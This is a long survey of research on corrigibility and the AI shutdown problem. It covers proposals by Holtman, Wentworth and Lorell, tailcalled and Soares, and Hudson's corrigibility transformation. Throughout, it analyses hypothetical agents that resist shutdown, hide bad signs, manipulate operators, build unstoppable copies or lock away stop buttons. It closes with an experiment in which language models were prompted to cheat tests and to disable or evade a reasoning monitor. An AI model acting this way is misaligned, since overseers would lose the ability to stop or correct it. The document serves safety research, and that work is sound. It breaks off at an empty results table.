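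The same arrangement can let people replace the agent's reward function through an input terminal. In Holtman's example, an agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to install a reward function that always returns 10^10000. An agent that expects to be scored by whatever function is installed later will take over the terminal, and will fight people for it even if it has only a 1 per cent chance of winning. If the planning world scores all future steps by the currently installed function, the agent gains nothing by tampering and makes the paperclips.

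But this agent is indifferent only to the terminal's signal. It might still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips, so Holtman suggests keeping the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap metal nearby. The agent also faces a version of the problem that Taylor described for buttons that fail. In earlier simulations of a similar agent, the people in the planning world attacked the agent because their terminal did not work, which had complicated effects on the real agent's behaviour.

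Holtman does not solve the problem of created agents. Like a utility-indifferent agent, this agent never plans for being stopped, so it has no reason to build helpers that stop when it does.

### Side effects and stability

A path-specific objective makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. The method therefore suits states that need protection mainly from attackers. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. Similarly, making someone type a repository's name before deleting it prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker.

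A single example can show that a state is unstable, but proving that it is stable is hard. The recommender simulation failed the test by design, since users grew interested in whatever they saw. Real cases may be less obvious. For example, the content that interests a person most might also radicalize them, so a system designed only to interest them would radicalize them anyway.

A manager's readiness to request a stop may well change over time. People come to trust a system that has caused no trouble for months, and they check it less often. An agent that gains nothing from this trust may still produce it by doing its job. Carey later defined *impact incentives*, which cover an agent's tendency to influence a variable either as a means or as a side effect. Designers can use this concept to look for influence that a path-specific objective does not remove.

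### Effects that no experiment can measure

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the path-specific effects this objective relies on cannot be identified from experiments in their setting, except for effects over a single step. The problem arises when an action changes a variable that feeds both a permitted path and a blocked one. The variable must take its actual value on the permitted path and its default value on the blocked path, but in any one run it can take only one of them.

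Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a new supplier. An evening's trading with it is worth 10 if the goods arrive on time and nothing if they are late. They are late on 40 per cent of evenings. With the usual supplier, trading is worth 8, and the manager asks for a stop on 40 per cent of evenings. If the usual supplier is the default, the new supplier's score depends on how often both its goods would arrive on time and the manager would not have asked for a stop with the usual supplier.

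If the two kinds of trouble fall on the same evenings, the new supplier scores 0.6 × 10 = 6. If they never coincide, it scores 0.2 × 10 = 2. The usual supplier scores 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so the agent's best choice depends on the overlap. An experiment with either supplier shows how often its own kind of trouble occurs, but not whether the other kind would have occurred on the same evenings.

Assuming the two are independent gives a score of 3.6. A simulator can give a better estimate by replaying an evening with the same random events but a different supplier. A wrong estimate leads to poor choices but does not restore the incentive, as long as the default values stay independent of the agent's action. The designers also have to draw the right diagram and observe the delicate state well enough to predict it, which is hard when that state is something like a belief.

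### Influence without an incentive

An agent may behave as if it were manipulating a variable even when its objective gives it no incentive to control that variable. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised this objection to a system for choosing social media posts proposed in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020). The system maximizes the clicks it would expect if users still held their original opinions, rather than actual clicks.

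The design can help. In a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post, Holtman imagines a site that suggests five posts in turn, where users leave as soon as they decline one. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post 40 per cent of the time, but doing so changes their opinion, and they then click on every panda post. The expected number of clicks is 2 for five panda posts and about 0.97 for five cat posts. A system that ignores the change of opinion calculates only 0.66 expected clicks for the panda posts, so it shows cats.

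*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a case where this fails. A mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon, so that the player loses, overrates the weapon and buys it. To remove the system's incentive to change the player's ranking of weapons, the designers tell it to predict purchases as if the ranking had stayed the same.

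This works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy sword of equal quality, because the player learns the same skills from either opponent, so only the ranking could lead them to buy the flashy one. But if the expensive weapon is a mace, a player who loses to it learns something about how to use one.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking | Skill learned | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
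| Sword | Unchanged | Sword | Sword |
| Mace | Overrates the mace | Mace | Mace |
| Mace | Unchanged | Mace | Never observed |

The system has to predict the last row, which never occurs in its data, and two rules fit everything it has seen. If it has learned that the ranking determines purchases, it predicts a sword and the safeguard works. If it has learned that skill determines them, it predicts a mace and goes on matching players with mace-wielding opponents as if there were no safeguard. Even if the last row occasionally occurs, the players in it may be unusual, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and the system would then base its treatment of everyone on them.

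Carey and colleagues had already warned that the lack of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can act as a proxy for another. The designers accepted the point in their reply to the post. Everitt and colleagues now call the incentive "instrumental" to separate control as a means from control as a side effect. Armstrong thought the danger was greater than the term "side effect" suggests, because the agent can learn to act as if manipulation were its purpose. Holtman proposed treating the player's skill as delicate too. Treating more variables as delicate further weakens the manipulation, but it also makes the system worse at selling anything, and eventually it would be simpler to choose opponents at random.

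The purchasing agent could fail in the same way. Suppose that in its records, every plain report of bad signs led to a stop request and no trading, while every evening with hidden signs passed without a request and earned 9. The path-specific objective depends on what happens when the agent hides the signs and the request comes anyway, a case missing from its records. An agent that has learned "a request ends trading" expects to earn nothing in that case, but one that has learned "a plain report ends trading" expects to earn 9, so it hides the signs.

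Developers can fill this gap in the records by sending stop requests on random evenings, including evenings when the agent has hidden something. They have no comparable way to set what the manager thinks of the agent.

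## Preparing for both answers: two subagents, and training with fixed human wishes

A causally indifferent agent scores each plan under both answers and adds the two scores. Two forum posts develop this idea. One gives each answer its own subagent, a goal-seeking part inside the agent, and lets the two subagents negotiate. The other trains the agent on simulated people who either try to stop it or never do, regardless of how it behaves.

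### Two subagents with a veto each

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell wanted an agent that responds to its stop button without manipulating it, and that builds only agents of the same kind. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, start from the three-step problem that Soares and colleagues posed, but place two subagents inside the agent:

- The normal subagent maximizes E[Rᴺ | do(H=1), observations].
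- The shutdown subagent maximizes E[Rˢ | do(H=0), observations].

The agent takes an action only if both subagents agree to it, and otherwise takes a default action. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents reason very well, can make binding contracts, and could both do better than the default. They then make three claims.

First, each subagent bets all its influence on the button's position. The normal subagent plans as if the button will certainly stay up, so it loses nothing by promising to obey the shutdown subagent if the button goes down. The shutdown subagent plans as if the button will certainly go down, so it loses nothing by making the opposite promise. Once the button's position is known, one subagent takes full control, and the agent pursues Rˢ if the button is down or Rᴺ if it is up.

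The second claim is that the agent keeps its options open, because its first action must be at least as good as the default for both subagents. In the earlier example of a helper without an off switch, a causally indifferent agent with equal weights rejects the helper only if k, the penalty for leaving it running, is above 2. If the default is to work without the helper, the shutdown subagent vetoes the helper for any k above zero, unless the normal subagent offers something in return.

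The third claim is that the agent will not manipulate the button, because nothing in either subagent's model affects the button. Wentworth and Lorell are least sure of this claim. They worry that bets with outsiders, who use ordinary models, might give the agent a reason to interfere.

Tom Everitt, Carey's co-author, commented that the design seemed closely related to causal indifference. If the subagents can randomize, and they reach a bargain where neither could do better without the other doing worse, that bargain maximizes some weighted sum of the two objectives, as Taylor's agent does. Wentworth wrote in the comments that the probability the whole agent appears to assign to a press would mostly reflect the subagents' bargaining power. The main addition is therefore the veto, which guarantees each subagent at least its default. The design also makes the same bad bets as causal indifference.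 One suggested fix is to add a third subagent that uses the real model and cares only about winning bets against the other two, but this might again give the agent a reason to influence the button.

### Why the subagents need different models

Two subagents that shared the agent's real beliefs could make a deal to manipulate the button. Suppose that if a fair coin lands heads, the purchasing agent's trading this evening is worth 1 and the manager lets the agent run. If it lands tails, trading would be worth 10, but the manager stops the agent. The subagents could agree to press the button after heads and block it after tails. The chance of stopping remains one half, so the shutdown subagent loses nothing, but trading is now worth 10 whenever it happens. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a similar trade by an agent that has no preference between being stopped and carrying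 on.

A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* argued that such deals would still happen with the different models. In the commenter's example, somebody has entered the agent in a lottery, and winning would bring it many paperclips and make it harder to shut down. The commenter reduced the case to three equally likely scenarios.

| Scenario | Button | Normal subagent's utility | Shutdown subagent's utility |
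|---|---|---|---|
| A | Goes down | 0 | 0 |
| B | Stays up | 0 | 0 |
| C | The agent controls it | 6 | −6 |

The agent has to decide in advance what to do with the button in scenario C. Suppose first that each subagent conditions on its own answer. If the agent plans to press the button, the button stays up only in B, so the normal subagent expects 0. It goes down in A and C, so the shutdown subagent expects (0 − 6)/2 = −3. If the agent plans to leave the button up, the normal subagent averages B and C and expects 3, while the shutdown subagent considers only A and expects 0.

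| Plan for scenario C | Normal (conditioning) | Shutdown (conditioning) | Normal (intervening) | Shutdown (intervening) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leave it up | **3** | **0** | 2 | −2 |

Both subagents prefer to leave the button up, so they would agree to use their control over it. The plan only moves scenario C from the cases the shutdown subagent considers to those the normal subagent considers, without changing what happens to either subagent in C.

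With interventions, each subagent considers all three scenarios whatever the plan is. The normal subagent expects (0 + 0 + 6)/3 = 2 and the shutdown subagent expects −2, so neither gains from controlling the button. The commenter accepted that the objection had assumed conditioning.

### A button in a vault

The same commenter then found a different fault. Both subagents plan as if the button moves by itself, so neither has any reason to let people near it. They want to know its position because they have bet everything on it. They would willingly put the button in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors, with no humans inside.

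The design therefore protects the signal from the button to the agent, but not a person's ability to reach the button. Wentworth confirmed that the shutdown subagent would not veto removing the button. Hopefully the normal subagent won't bother to remove it, but only because it expects no one to press the button. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that the agent would not particularly care if it killed its operators as a side effect.

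### Choosing the default action

The agent can fail to work at all if its default is to do nothing, which is the obvious choice. In the purchasing example, the year-long contract is worth 10 if the agent keeps running and −6 if the manager stops it, and the monthly order is worth 8 and −1. If placing no orders is worth 0 either way, the shutdown subagent vetoes both purchases. If the monthly order is the default instead, the shutdown subagent vetoes only the year-long contract, but the designers first have to find that good action themselves. One commenter thought choosing the default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem.

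Another suggested keeping "do nothing" as the default and adding a second way of doing nothing that gives the shutdown subagent a reward of 1. The two subagents could then agree to toss a coin each evening, placing the monthly order on heads and taking the rewarded rest on tails. The shutdown subagent breaks even, because ½ × (−1) + ½ × 1 = 0, and the normal subagent gets 4 on average. If resting earned a reward of 9, the agent would need to rest only one evening in ten. But if the reward is above 19, the normal subagent does better by trading rewarded rest for the other's consent to the year-long contract, the kind of commitment the veto was meant to prevent.

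These figures assume that the normal subagent keeps all the gains from the deal. Wentworth and Lorell want it to have most of the bargaining power, so that the agent is useful, but a subagent with a veto can threaten to block everything unless it gets an equal share. Vetoes that work only some of the time would weaken both the threat and the protection. The proposal also assumes that the subagents negotiate, but another commenter pointed out that they would have a reason to destroy each other before the button is pressed, to get rid of the veto.

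Long-term investments raise a similar problem. Suppose an investment costs 1 now and pays 10 at every later step. A subagent that expects to be stopped at the next step counts only the cost. Wentworth answered that a cost to the normal subagent need not be a cost to the shutdown subagent, which has a different utility function. This is true, but a shutdown objective that ignores money also gives the agent no reason to avoid expensive commitments such as the year-long contract.

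### More than one chance to press the button

An agent that prepares for only a single press is free to make the button irrelevant afterwards. The normal subagent could propose building a successor that shuts down if the button is pressed in the first round, and otherwise pursues Rᴺ forever. The shutdown subagent expects a press in that round, so it has no objection. If nobody presses the button then, the successor has no reason to respond to later presses and may eventually destroy the button. Another commenter replied that the basic model includes only one chance to press the button and aims to be safe only for that one.

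Wentworth and Lorell extend the design by adding a subagent for every time at which the button might first go down, plus one for the case where it never does:

- The "never" subagent maximizes E[Rᴺ | do(H₁=1, H₂=1, …), observations].
- Subagent T maximizes E[Rˢ | do(H₁=1, …, H_{T−1}=1, H_T=0), observations].

This blocks the deal because a subagent that expects the first press in round five would veto a successor that ignores the button from round two on.

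Extending this method to other instructions quickly increases the number of vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a subagent for every possible sequence of instructions, which would mean more than a million subagents for 20 yes-or-no instructions. If each subagent independently had a 1 per cent chance of vetoing a plan, even 100 of them would block 63 per cent of plans. One commenter answered that subagents for neighboring times would want nearly the same things, so their vetoes would overlap. That seems right for a button pressed now or a second later, but the overlap would be much smaller between a subagent that wants a chocolate cake and one that wants a fusion power plant.

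### Fixing the wish instead of the button

The vault is possible because the interventions apply to the button itself. *Stop button* (2021), by a forum author who posts as tailcalled, intervenes one step earlier, on whether anybody tries to press it. The utility function is

U = Bₛ + V_f.

B records whether the button goes down and the AI shuts down, for example within a minute. V is the utility function the designers would otherwise have used, which may be unsafe. The subscript s means that B takes the value it would have if somebody tried to press the button, and f means that V takes the value it would have if nobody tried.

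Suppose trading and a successful shutdown are each worth 10. A person who tries to press the button succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and if nobody tries, the button still gets pressed by accident 1 per cent of the time. Monitoring people closely enough to press the button for them reduces the value of trading by 0.2. These made-up figures give the following scores.

| Conduct | V_f | Bₛ | Total |
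|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 9.9 | 9.5 | 19.4 |
| Lock the button away | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button at once | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Monitor people and press it for them | 9.7 | 10 | 19.7 |
| Launch a copy without a button | 10 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| Launch the copy, then press the button | 10 | 10 | **20** |

The agent has good reason not to lock the button away or press it itself. Changing people's minds about stopping it has no effect on either term. But the result depends on scale. If a successful shutdown were worth only 0.1, the agent would score higher by locking the button away (10) than by leaving it alone (9.995).

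The other rows show the weaknesses. The author expected the agent to monitor people for any sign that they wanted to stop it, but didn't consider this a terrible problem. The agent would also want to keep people alive, possibly in conditions worse than death, so that they could express this wish.

A more serious flaw, which the post acknowledges, is that the AI can launch copies of itself. In one of the post's test cases, an AI stops when asked while its drones go on to kill everyone, and it still scores high on both terms. In the comments, Nate Soares, the lead author of *Corrigibility*, pointed out that the AI could satisfy both terms by making a copy and pressing its own button. The post's author replied that this called for a separate measure of the agent's impact. Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown also solves the problem in theory. If B required every agent the AI created to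 stop as well, launching the copy would score only 10.

### When people have reasons for wanting to stop it

The post suggests training the agent inside a learned model of the world, with one part for physics and another for people's actions. The developers run each scenario with two versions of the people, and the agent's actions never affect which version it gets. In one, somebody tries to stop the agent, and training adjusts its policy to increase B. In the other, nobody tries to stop it, and training adjusts its policy to increase V.

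Soares doubted that an agent trained like this could ignore its influence on people and still listen to them. If its prospects worsen and being stopped starts to look attractive, it won't frighten people into pressing the button, because it gives no weight to wishes it has caused. But if people see it preparing something terrible and rush to stop it, it has caused that wish too, so by the same logic it could lock the doors.

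*Stop button* replied that training would prevent this. The simulation lets the agent carry out its current policy, including anything that would alarm people, and then makes somebody try to stop it. If the policy is to lock the doors, the person fails and training discourages the policy. The agent therefore learns to let people stop it even when they have good reasons for wanting to. If they already want to stop it, imposing the wish changes nothing.

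This answers the Tuesday case well, provided the simulated people make their attempts in realistic ways and at many different times, as the post also recommends. Otherwise the agent might respond only to the kinds of attempt it saw in training.

### Frightening people to find out which case it is in

Soares also suspected that the agent would learn to frighten people to test whether they could stop it. If people who ought to be terrified don't try to stop it, something must be preventing them, so the agent is in the case where V counts.

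Whether this works depends on how the simulation begins. Suppose that in half the training runs nobody ever tries to stop the agent. In the other half, people react normally at first, and the developers later impose the wish to stop it. On any given day, people reacting normally have a 5 per cent chance of trying to stop the agent if it behaves well and a 90 per cent chance if it frightens them. If the agent behaves well for a day and nobody tries to stop it, the chance that it is in the second kind of run is 0.95/1.95, or 49 per cent. If it frightens people and nobody tries to stop it, the chance is 0.1/1.1, or 9 per cent. Frightening people therefore gives the agent useful information about which kind of run it is in.

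The post described a setup like this, but its author called this a mistake in the explanation. In the intended version, the second kind of run starts with people who don't try to stop the agent whatever it does, and they come to want to stop it later, at a time unrelated to its conduct. The chance that nobody tries to stop the agent on a given day is then the same whether or not it frightens anyone, so it learns just as much by watching.

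Soares found another problem when the wish could change several times during a run. The agent might resist an early attempt to stop it, expecting a later change to decide which objective counted. The author responded by defining the two cases more strictly, as one in which somebody tries to stop the agent at some point and one in which nobody ever does. The agent can then tell from a single attempt which case it is in.

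### What happens when nothing fixes the wish

Soares's deeper objection is that the real world fits neither case. Throughout training, people's wish to stop the agent is independent of what it does. After deployment, the agent notices that people react to its behavior. Soares imagines it concluding that it has left training and that its utility function no longer says what to do. It might then keep people from shutting it down while it waits for something to make their wishes independent of its actions again.

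*Stop button* gives reasons to doubt that the agent would reason this way. Neural networks learn general rules from data, and every training run would contradict the rule that bad behavior makes people want to stop the agent. A network has ample capacity to learn an exception for this one kind of reaction. Most people are also comfortable with exceptions to their general beliefs. And if the agent shuts down soon after somebody first tries to stop it, it has little time to discover that anything has changed.

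Soares answered that a capable agent would not accept such an exception, because everything else it had observed would support ordinary cause and effect. It would look for whatever was interfering with people's behavior, even without a direct reward for doing so. Evolution did not select specifically for inventing condoms, but people invented them by combining general problem-solving ability with other desires. An agent that learns to investigate surprises because this helps it make paperclips may likewise investigate its operators.

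Neither side had an experiment to settle the matter. The author later admitted having underestimated the objection, while Soares separated how the agent should be trained from what it should believe. Soares arrived at a version in which the agent is certain that it can't affect how people's desire to stop it changes over time. It pursues B if that desire ever rises above some threshold, and V otherwise. Soares could not immediately find a flaw in this version and called it progress, because such an agent has no reason to hide that its aims conflict with people's. The author pointed out that, given unlimited time, almost any randomly varying desire will cross the threshold, so the agent might as well press the button at once.

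Soares's colleagues had already considered a similar design, in which a hidden variable determines whether the agent should stop. Unlike their agent, the one in *Stop button* treats the button as evidence about this variable. This gives it a reason to keep the button available but makes it depend on a more fragile false belief.

### Why one bit is easier than a conversation

The follow-up post *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (2021) accepts that Soares's objection is a serious obstacle to using the method for anything beyond a stop button. Its example is an AI that orders food for a meetup. In each training run, the developers secretly choose a food and make the simulated people ask for it, whatever the AI does. The AI learns to listen because what people say is its only evidence of which food will earn the reward.

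At a real meetup, people object just after the AI suggests something they dislike. One objection could be a coincidence, but after several, the AI can infer that people are reacting to its suggestions. Their comments then no longer look like evidence about a secretly chosen food, so the AI loses its reason to listen to them.

Training does little to prevent this. Suppose that in the simulation an objection immediately follows a suggestion by chance one time in ten. Five in a row would then happen only once in 100,000 sequences of five suggestions. An AI that stops listening after five would lose almost nothing in training, but at a real meetup it could hear five in a row within minutes. The post considers training for the worst case, but this would probably prepare the AI for extreme and unhelpful situations. Making the simulated people more realistic would mean letting them react to the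 AI, which would bring back its incentive to manipulate them. The post concludes that "nothing seems scalable so far".

The author still thinks the method can work for a stop button, because the interaction can end at the first sign that somebody wants to stop the agent. But people often show doubts long before they act on them. A manager might question the purchasing agent's orders for weeks before pressing the button. If the agent treats the first complaint as a request to stop, it will stop far too often, but if it waits for a definite attempt, it will have had weeks to learn that the manager's opinion depends on what it does.

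## The corrigibility transformation: valuing actions as if the update had been refused

Training with fixed wishes prepares an agent for people who never react to it, but it won't meet such people in use. Rubi Hudson, a researcher at the University of Toronto, instead has the agent suppose that it will refuse the request, which it could really do. *Corrigibility Transformation*, which Hudson published in October 2025 and revised in August 2026, gives a method for turning nearly any goal into one under which an agent accepts changes. The agent gets the power to refuse, scores each action as if it were going to refuse, and then doesn't refuse. Hudson's forum post *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* describes this as replacing the "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button.

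The transformation covers every update to an agent's goal, and it treats shutdown as an update whose new goal is to stop at once. It applies only to requests made through channels the designers have chosen, such as a button, a code phrase or a timer, so the agent may still defend itself against a thief who tries to reprogram it.

### Building the new goal

An agent trained by reward normally tries to maximize its total future reward, discounting each reward by a factor γ for every step of delay. Hudson changes this goal in four steps.

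1. Set the discount factor to 0, so that only the current step counts, and make the reward for that step the predicted long-run value of the action under the original goal. The agent behaves as before, and it also resists as before, because an action that may get it stopped has a lower predicted value.
2. Let the agent refuse updates for free. With each action, it also decides whether to accept any update that arrives during that step. It then has no reason to pay for hiding or blocking requests, and all its resistance goes into one yes-or-no decision.
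3. Give accepting the same score as refusing, so that the agent is indifferent between them.
4. Add a small bonus for accepting.

The new reward is

R_C(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ × [i = accept], with γ_C = 0.

Here s is the state of the world, a is the action, and i is the decision to accept or refuse. Q(s, a, refuse) is the total discounted reward that the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes action a, refuses any update that arrives, and keeps pursuing that goal. The bonus δ can be any positive number, and the square bracket equals 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses.

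The agent earns the bonus for being willing to accept a request, whether or not one comes, so it gains nothing by provoking one. This design differs from proposals that reward the shutdown itself. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses making shutdown an AI's primary goal, with useful work either as its second choice or as a condition of being turned off.

The score doesn't depend on what happens after the choice, so trainers can give the reward before the action takes effect. An agent that changed its own beliefs to expect more reward would do so too late to benefit, a protection that utility indifference lacks.

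### Two routes to a target

For example, a robot on a grid gains 20 for reaching its target and loses 1 for each move. The straight route takes four moves, and after two of them the robot crosses a tile that sends a stop signal half the time. A seven-move detour takes the robot past a switch that disables the tile. For simplicity, each route counts as a single action, and δ is 1. If the robot goes straight and accepts the signal, its expected reward is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 16 = 7.

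| Route | Decision | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Refuse | **16** | 16 |
| Straight | Accept | 7 | **17** |
| Detour | Refuse | 13 | 13 |
| Detour | Accept | 13 | 14 |

Under the original goal, the robot goes straight and ignores the signal. If the designers only removed its ability to refuse, it would compare 7 with 13 and make the detour to disable the tile. Under the transformed goal, it goes straight and accepts, which was the worst option under the original goal.

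The size of δ doesn't affect the robot's choice of route because both routes receive it. A reward given only when the robot stops would be harder to set. It would have to exceed 18 for the robot to prefer accepting over refusing, but then the robot would also prefer being stopped over reaching the target. It might then wait on the tile until the signal came.

### What the theorem covers

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if, for any set of situations, the agent's best actions would stay the same if requests made through the designated channels in those situations left its goal unchanged. An action that is best in both cases is not best because of its effect on updates.

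The first part of the main theorem is that the transformation makes every *basic* goal corrigible. A goal is basic if its rewards don't depend on which goal the agent holds. Making paperclips is a basic goal, but remaining an agent that wants paperclips is not. The theorem holds for basic goals because the transformation scores each action as if the agent had refused the update, so the scores don't change if update requests stop working.

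According to the second part, until the first request arrives, the agent performs as well on its original goal as an agent that pursues that goal directly and can refuse requests without penalty. This holds only if the outcomes of actions don't depend on which goal the agent has. The condition fails if, for example, suppliers offer better terms to agents they know people can correct. Hudson expects most such differences to favor the transformed goal.

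Hudson's definition is about the agent's reasons, so it doesn't guarantee obedience. Obedience comes from the bonus for accepting requests. If the designers attached the bonus to refusing instead, the same proof would hold, and the agent would refuse every request. The agent decides whether to accept before it knows whether a request will come, so it responds the same way to a request imposed at random.

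The revised version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that these goals perform as well as any corrigible goal can and give the agent a reason to allow overrides during an action. Hudson also proves, under a further condition, that no goal whose reward depends on the action's consequences can make the agent tolerate such overrides.

Hudson names two main limitations, one of which is that the approach relies on causal decision theory, under which an agent judges an action only by what it causes. An agent that saw its present choice as also settling what its later selves would do might make sacrifices for them and expect the same in return, and so plan ahead despite a discount factor of 0. A commenter on *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* objected that training by reward shapes a whole policy rather than single decisions, so it need not produce causal reasoners. Hudson thinks it probably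 does, and would otherwise train for causal reasoning directly, but concedes that this might not be robust.

### Why the refusal has to be real

In many of the earlier designs, the agent plans as if a working button will fail or people won't react to what they see. Hudson's agent plans as if it had refused the update, which it can actually do, so developers can check its predictions by letting it refuse and observing what happens.

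In practice, a part of the agent's neural network called the critic makes these predictions. If no request arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same results, so the critic can learn about both at once. If a request does arrive, the critic can learn what refusing leads to only when the agent refuses. Hudson therefore lets the agent refuse some requests, and conjectures that the refusal rate could fall to zero over time. Until then the agent isn't certain to obey, but repeating the request brings the probability close to one. If the agent refuses 1 per cent of requests at random, it will refuse three in a row only once in a million times.

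Bad predictions don't remove the incentive to accept, because the same estimate appears in both scores, but they can change which action the robot chooses. If the critic mistakenly mixes in results from runs where the robot accepted the signal, with weight w, it values the straight route at 16 − 9w instead of 16. When w is above one third, this value is below 13, and the robot goes back to disabling the tile. The commenter also pointed out that the critic has to learn in a setting where the agent still resists, which seems feasible only in simulation. Hudson replied that a pretrained model would need less of this training, and that the difficulty affects the training of any powerful AI.

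The transformation can cause trouble even when the agent predicts perfectly, because people react to a refusal. If the purchasing agent refused a manager's request, the manager might cut the power in the server room, just as if the stop button had failed. The transformed agent values its actions as if it had refused, so it has the same reason as a causally indifferent agent to take away the manager's key to that room, even though it will accept the request and the manager will never need the key.

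Hudson accepts that an agent may still resist people who use other channels. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* suggests that the agent will have less reason to resist if it expects people to try the designated channels first. That doesn't help here, because the agent's actions are scored as if people had already tried those channels and the agent had refused. Making the power switch a designated channel would let the agent veto its use, which would make the switch a poor backup.

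### What the original goal has to supply

An agent that can refuse an update without losing reward has no reason to give up reward to prevent updates in other ways, but it also has no reason to avoid other ways that lose no reward. If the switch that disables the tile lay on the straight route, the robot would score 17 whether or not it pressed the switch. Hudson acknowledges this in a footnote and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the signals lowers the agent's reward. If pressing the switch also opened a shortcut, the robot would certainly press it.

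For the same reason, the agent won't repair a broken stop button. A repair with a penalty of 0.1 lowers its score by 0.1, and a working button adds nothing to the score because the agent scores its plans as if it were going to refuse. A causally indifferent agent would make the repair, since part of its score comes from the case in which it has to stop.

The original goal also has to make the purchasing agent vigilant and cautious, though the transformation helps somewhat with vigilance. The agent no longer gains anything from avoiding a request, so it reports bad signs plainly when hiding them has any downside for it. But if writing the report takes time away from trading, the agent won't write one unless the original goal rewards reports.

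Making the transformed agent cautious is harder. Given the earlier choice between a year-long supply contract and a monthly order, it signs the contract even if the original goal includes the full loss from being stopped partway through, because its actions are always scored as if it had refused to stop. The monthly order is worth 2 less if the agent keeps running, so to make the agent choose it, designers would have to reward the agent, while it is still running, for being easy to stop. For instance, they could add 3 for every evening without a long commitment.

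Hudson thinks some of this division of labor is correct. In a comment on an earlier forum post, *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Hudson treated an AI manipulating its programmers as a problem for *safe exploration*, the study of how an agent can avoid drastic and permanent effects while it learns. This keeps the definition of corrigibility simple, but Hudson agrees that nobody yet has the tools to make an AI's actions low-impact and reversible.

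### Extending the veto to created agents

A corrigible agent may still build a helper that nobody can stop, either because it takes fewer resources to make or because a stoppable one might get stopped. Suppose an evening's work is worth 12 with an unstoppable helper. Making a stoppable one takes extra resources that reduce the value by 0.5, so the work is worth 11.5 if nobody stops the helper and 8 if somebody does. If people stop it on 40 per cent of evenings, the expected value is 0.6 × 11.5 + 0.4 × 8 = 10.1. The agent would prefer the unstoppable helper unless building it carried a penalty of more than 1.9.

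Hudson's extension lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of all the agents it has created, and all the agents that those create. The extension scores each action as if the agent had refused all these updates. The stoppable helper then scores 11.5, and a penalty just above 0.5 is enough to make the agent prefer it to the unstoppable one. A smaller gap between the two helpers' scores is safer because the agent would give up reward, up to the size of the gap, to find an unstoppable helper that technically avoids the penalty.

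A second theorem extends the guarantees to agents that the system creates, assuming designers can list every action that creates an agent without this property. There is no accepted definition of creating an agent, which Hudson names as the other main limitation. Hudson doubts that anyone will find a complete definition, but hopes that a trained system could learn the category from examples.

Updating a created agent also requires approval from every predecessor that is still active. If the agent and ten predecessors each refuse 1 per cent of updates so that their predictions stay accurate, about one update in ten fails.

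### Two gridworld experiments

Hudson's first experiment resembles the robot example. To reach a target worth 32, an agent has to cross two tiles, each of which shuts it down 90 per cent of the time. One tile sends its signal through the designated channel, so the agent can refuse it, and the other does not. The agent can disable either tile by pressing a button. The desired behavior is to disable only the tile that does not use the designated channel, and to accept a shutdown signal from the other.

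Hudson compared the transformation, with δ = 8, to ordinary training and to three simple alternatives. The first alternative added a reward of 2 for shutting down when asked, the second added a reward of 128, and the third removed the ability to refuse. Hudson trained each configuration 64 times. The first two columns of results below are for the environment where both tiles start active.

| Configuration | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the designated tile | Reached the target when that tile was already off |
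|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | **89.1%** | 3.1% | 100% |
| Reward of 128 for shutdown | 9.4% | 10.9% | 98.4% |
| Reward of 2 for shutdown | 6.3% | 10.9% | 96.9% |
| No power to refuse | 0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary training | 6.3% | 10.9% | 98.4% |

Since the tile sends a signal only 90 per cent of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly every signal. The agents that could not refuse usually disabled the tile, as expected from the arithmetic in the robot example.

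The failure of the large reward is less informative. A reward of 128 is four times the value of the target, so an agent that understood it would seek out shutdown. But before the main training, every agent had practised on routes where it always refused, and few later discovered the reward for accepting. The transformed agents could collect their bonus at every step, which made the bonus much easier to learn.

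In the second experiment, the update changes the agent's goal. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it has a 90 per cent chance of triggering an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Hudson wanted agents to pick fruit whether or not it was supervised, and to accept the update when it came.

The transformed agents accepted the update in 98, 98 and 95 per cent of runs when fruit was on 60, 40 and 20 per cent of the squares, respectively. Agents given an extra reward of 64 for updating accepted it in 96, 88 and 74 per cent, and often walked past ripe fruit to look for supervised fruit. Ordinary agents accepted it in about 5 per cent of runs. Agents that couldn't refuse the update learned to avoid supervised fruit, and where fruit was most plentiful they also picked a third fewer ripe fruits than the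 ordinary agents.

### Language models and a monitor they could switch off

The revised version adds a test on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Hudson gave each model 64 programming problems from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification, so a program can pass only by cheating. In the prompt, Hudson told the models to cheat, warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning, and mentioned that disguising it could help. Another model, Qwen3.5-122B, acted as the monitor.

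Hudson compared three prompts. The first gave the model the goal of passing the tests without getting caught. The second also gave it a command that would disable the monitor. The third kept the command but replaced the goal with an instruction to think and write as though the model were going to disable the monitor, without doing so.

| Model | Disabled the monitor: second prompt | Third prompt | Disguised its reasoning: first prompt | Second prompt | Third prompt |
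|---|---|---|---|---|---|
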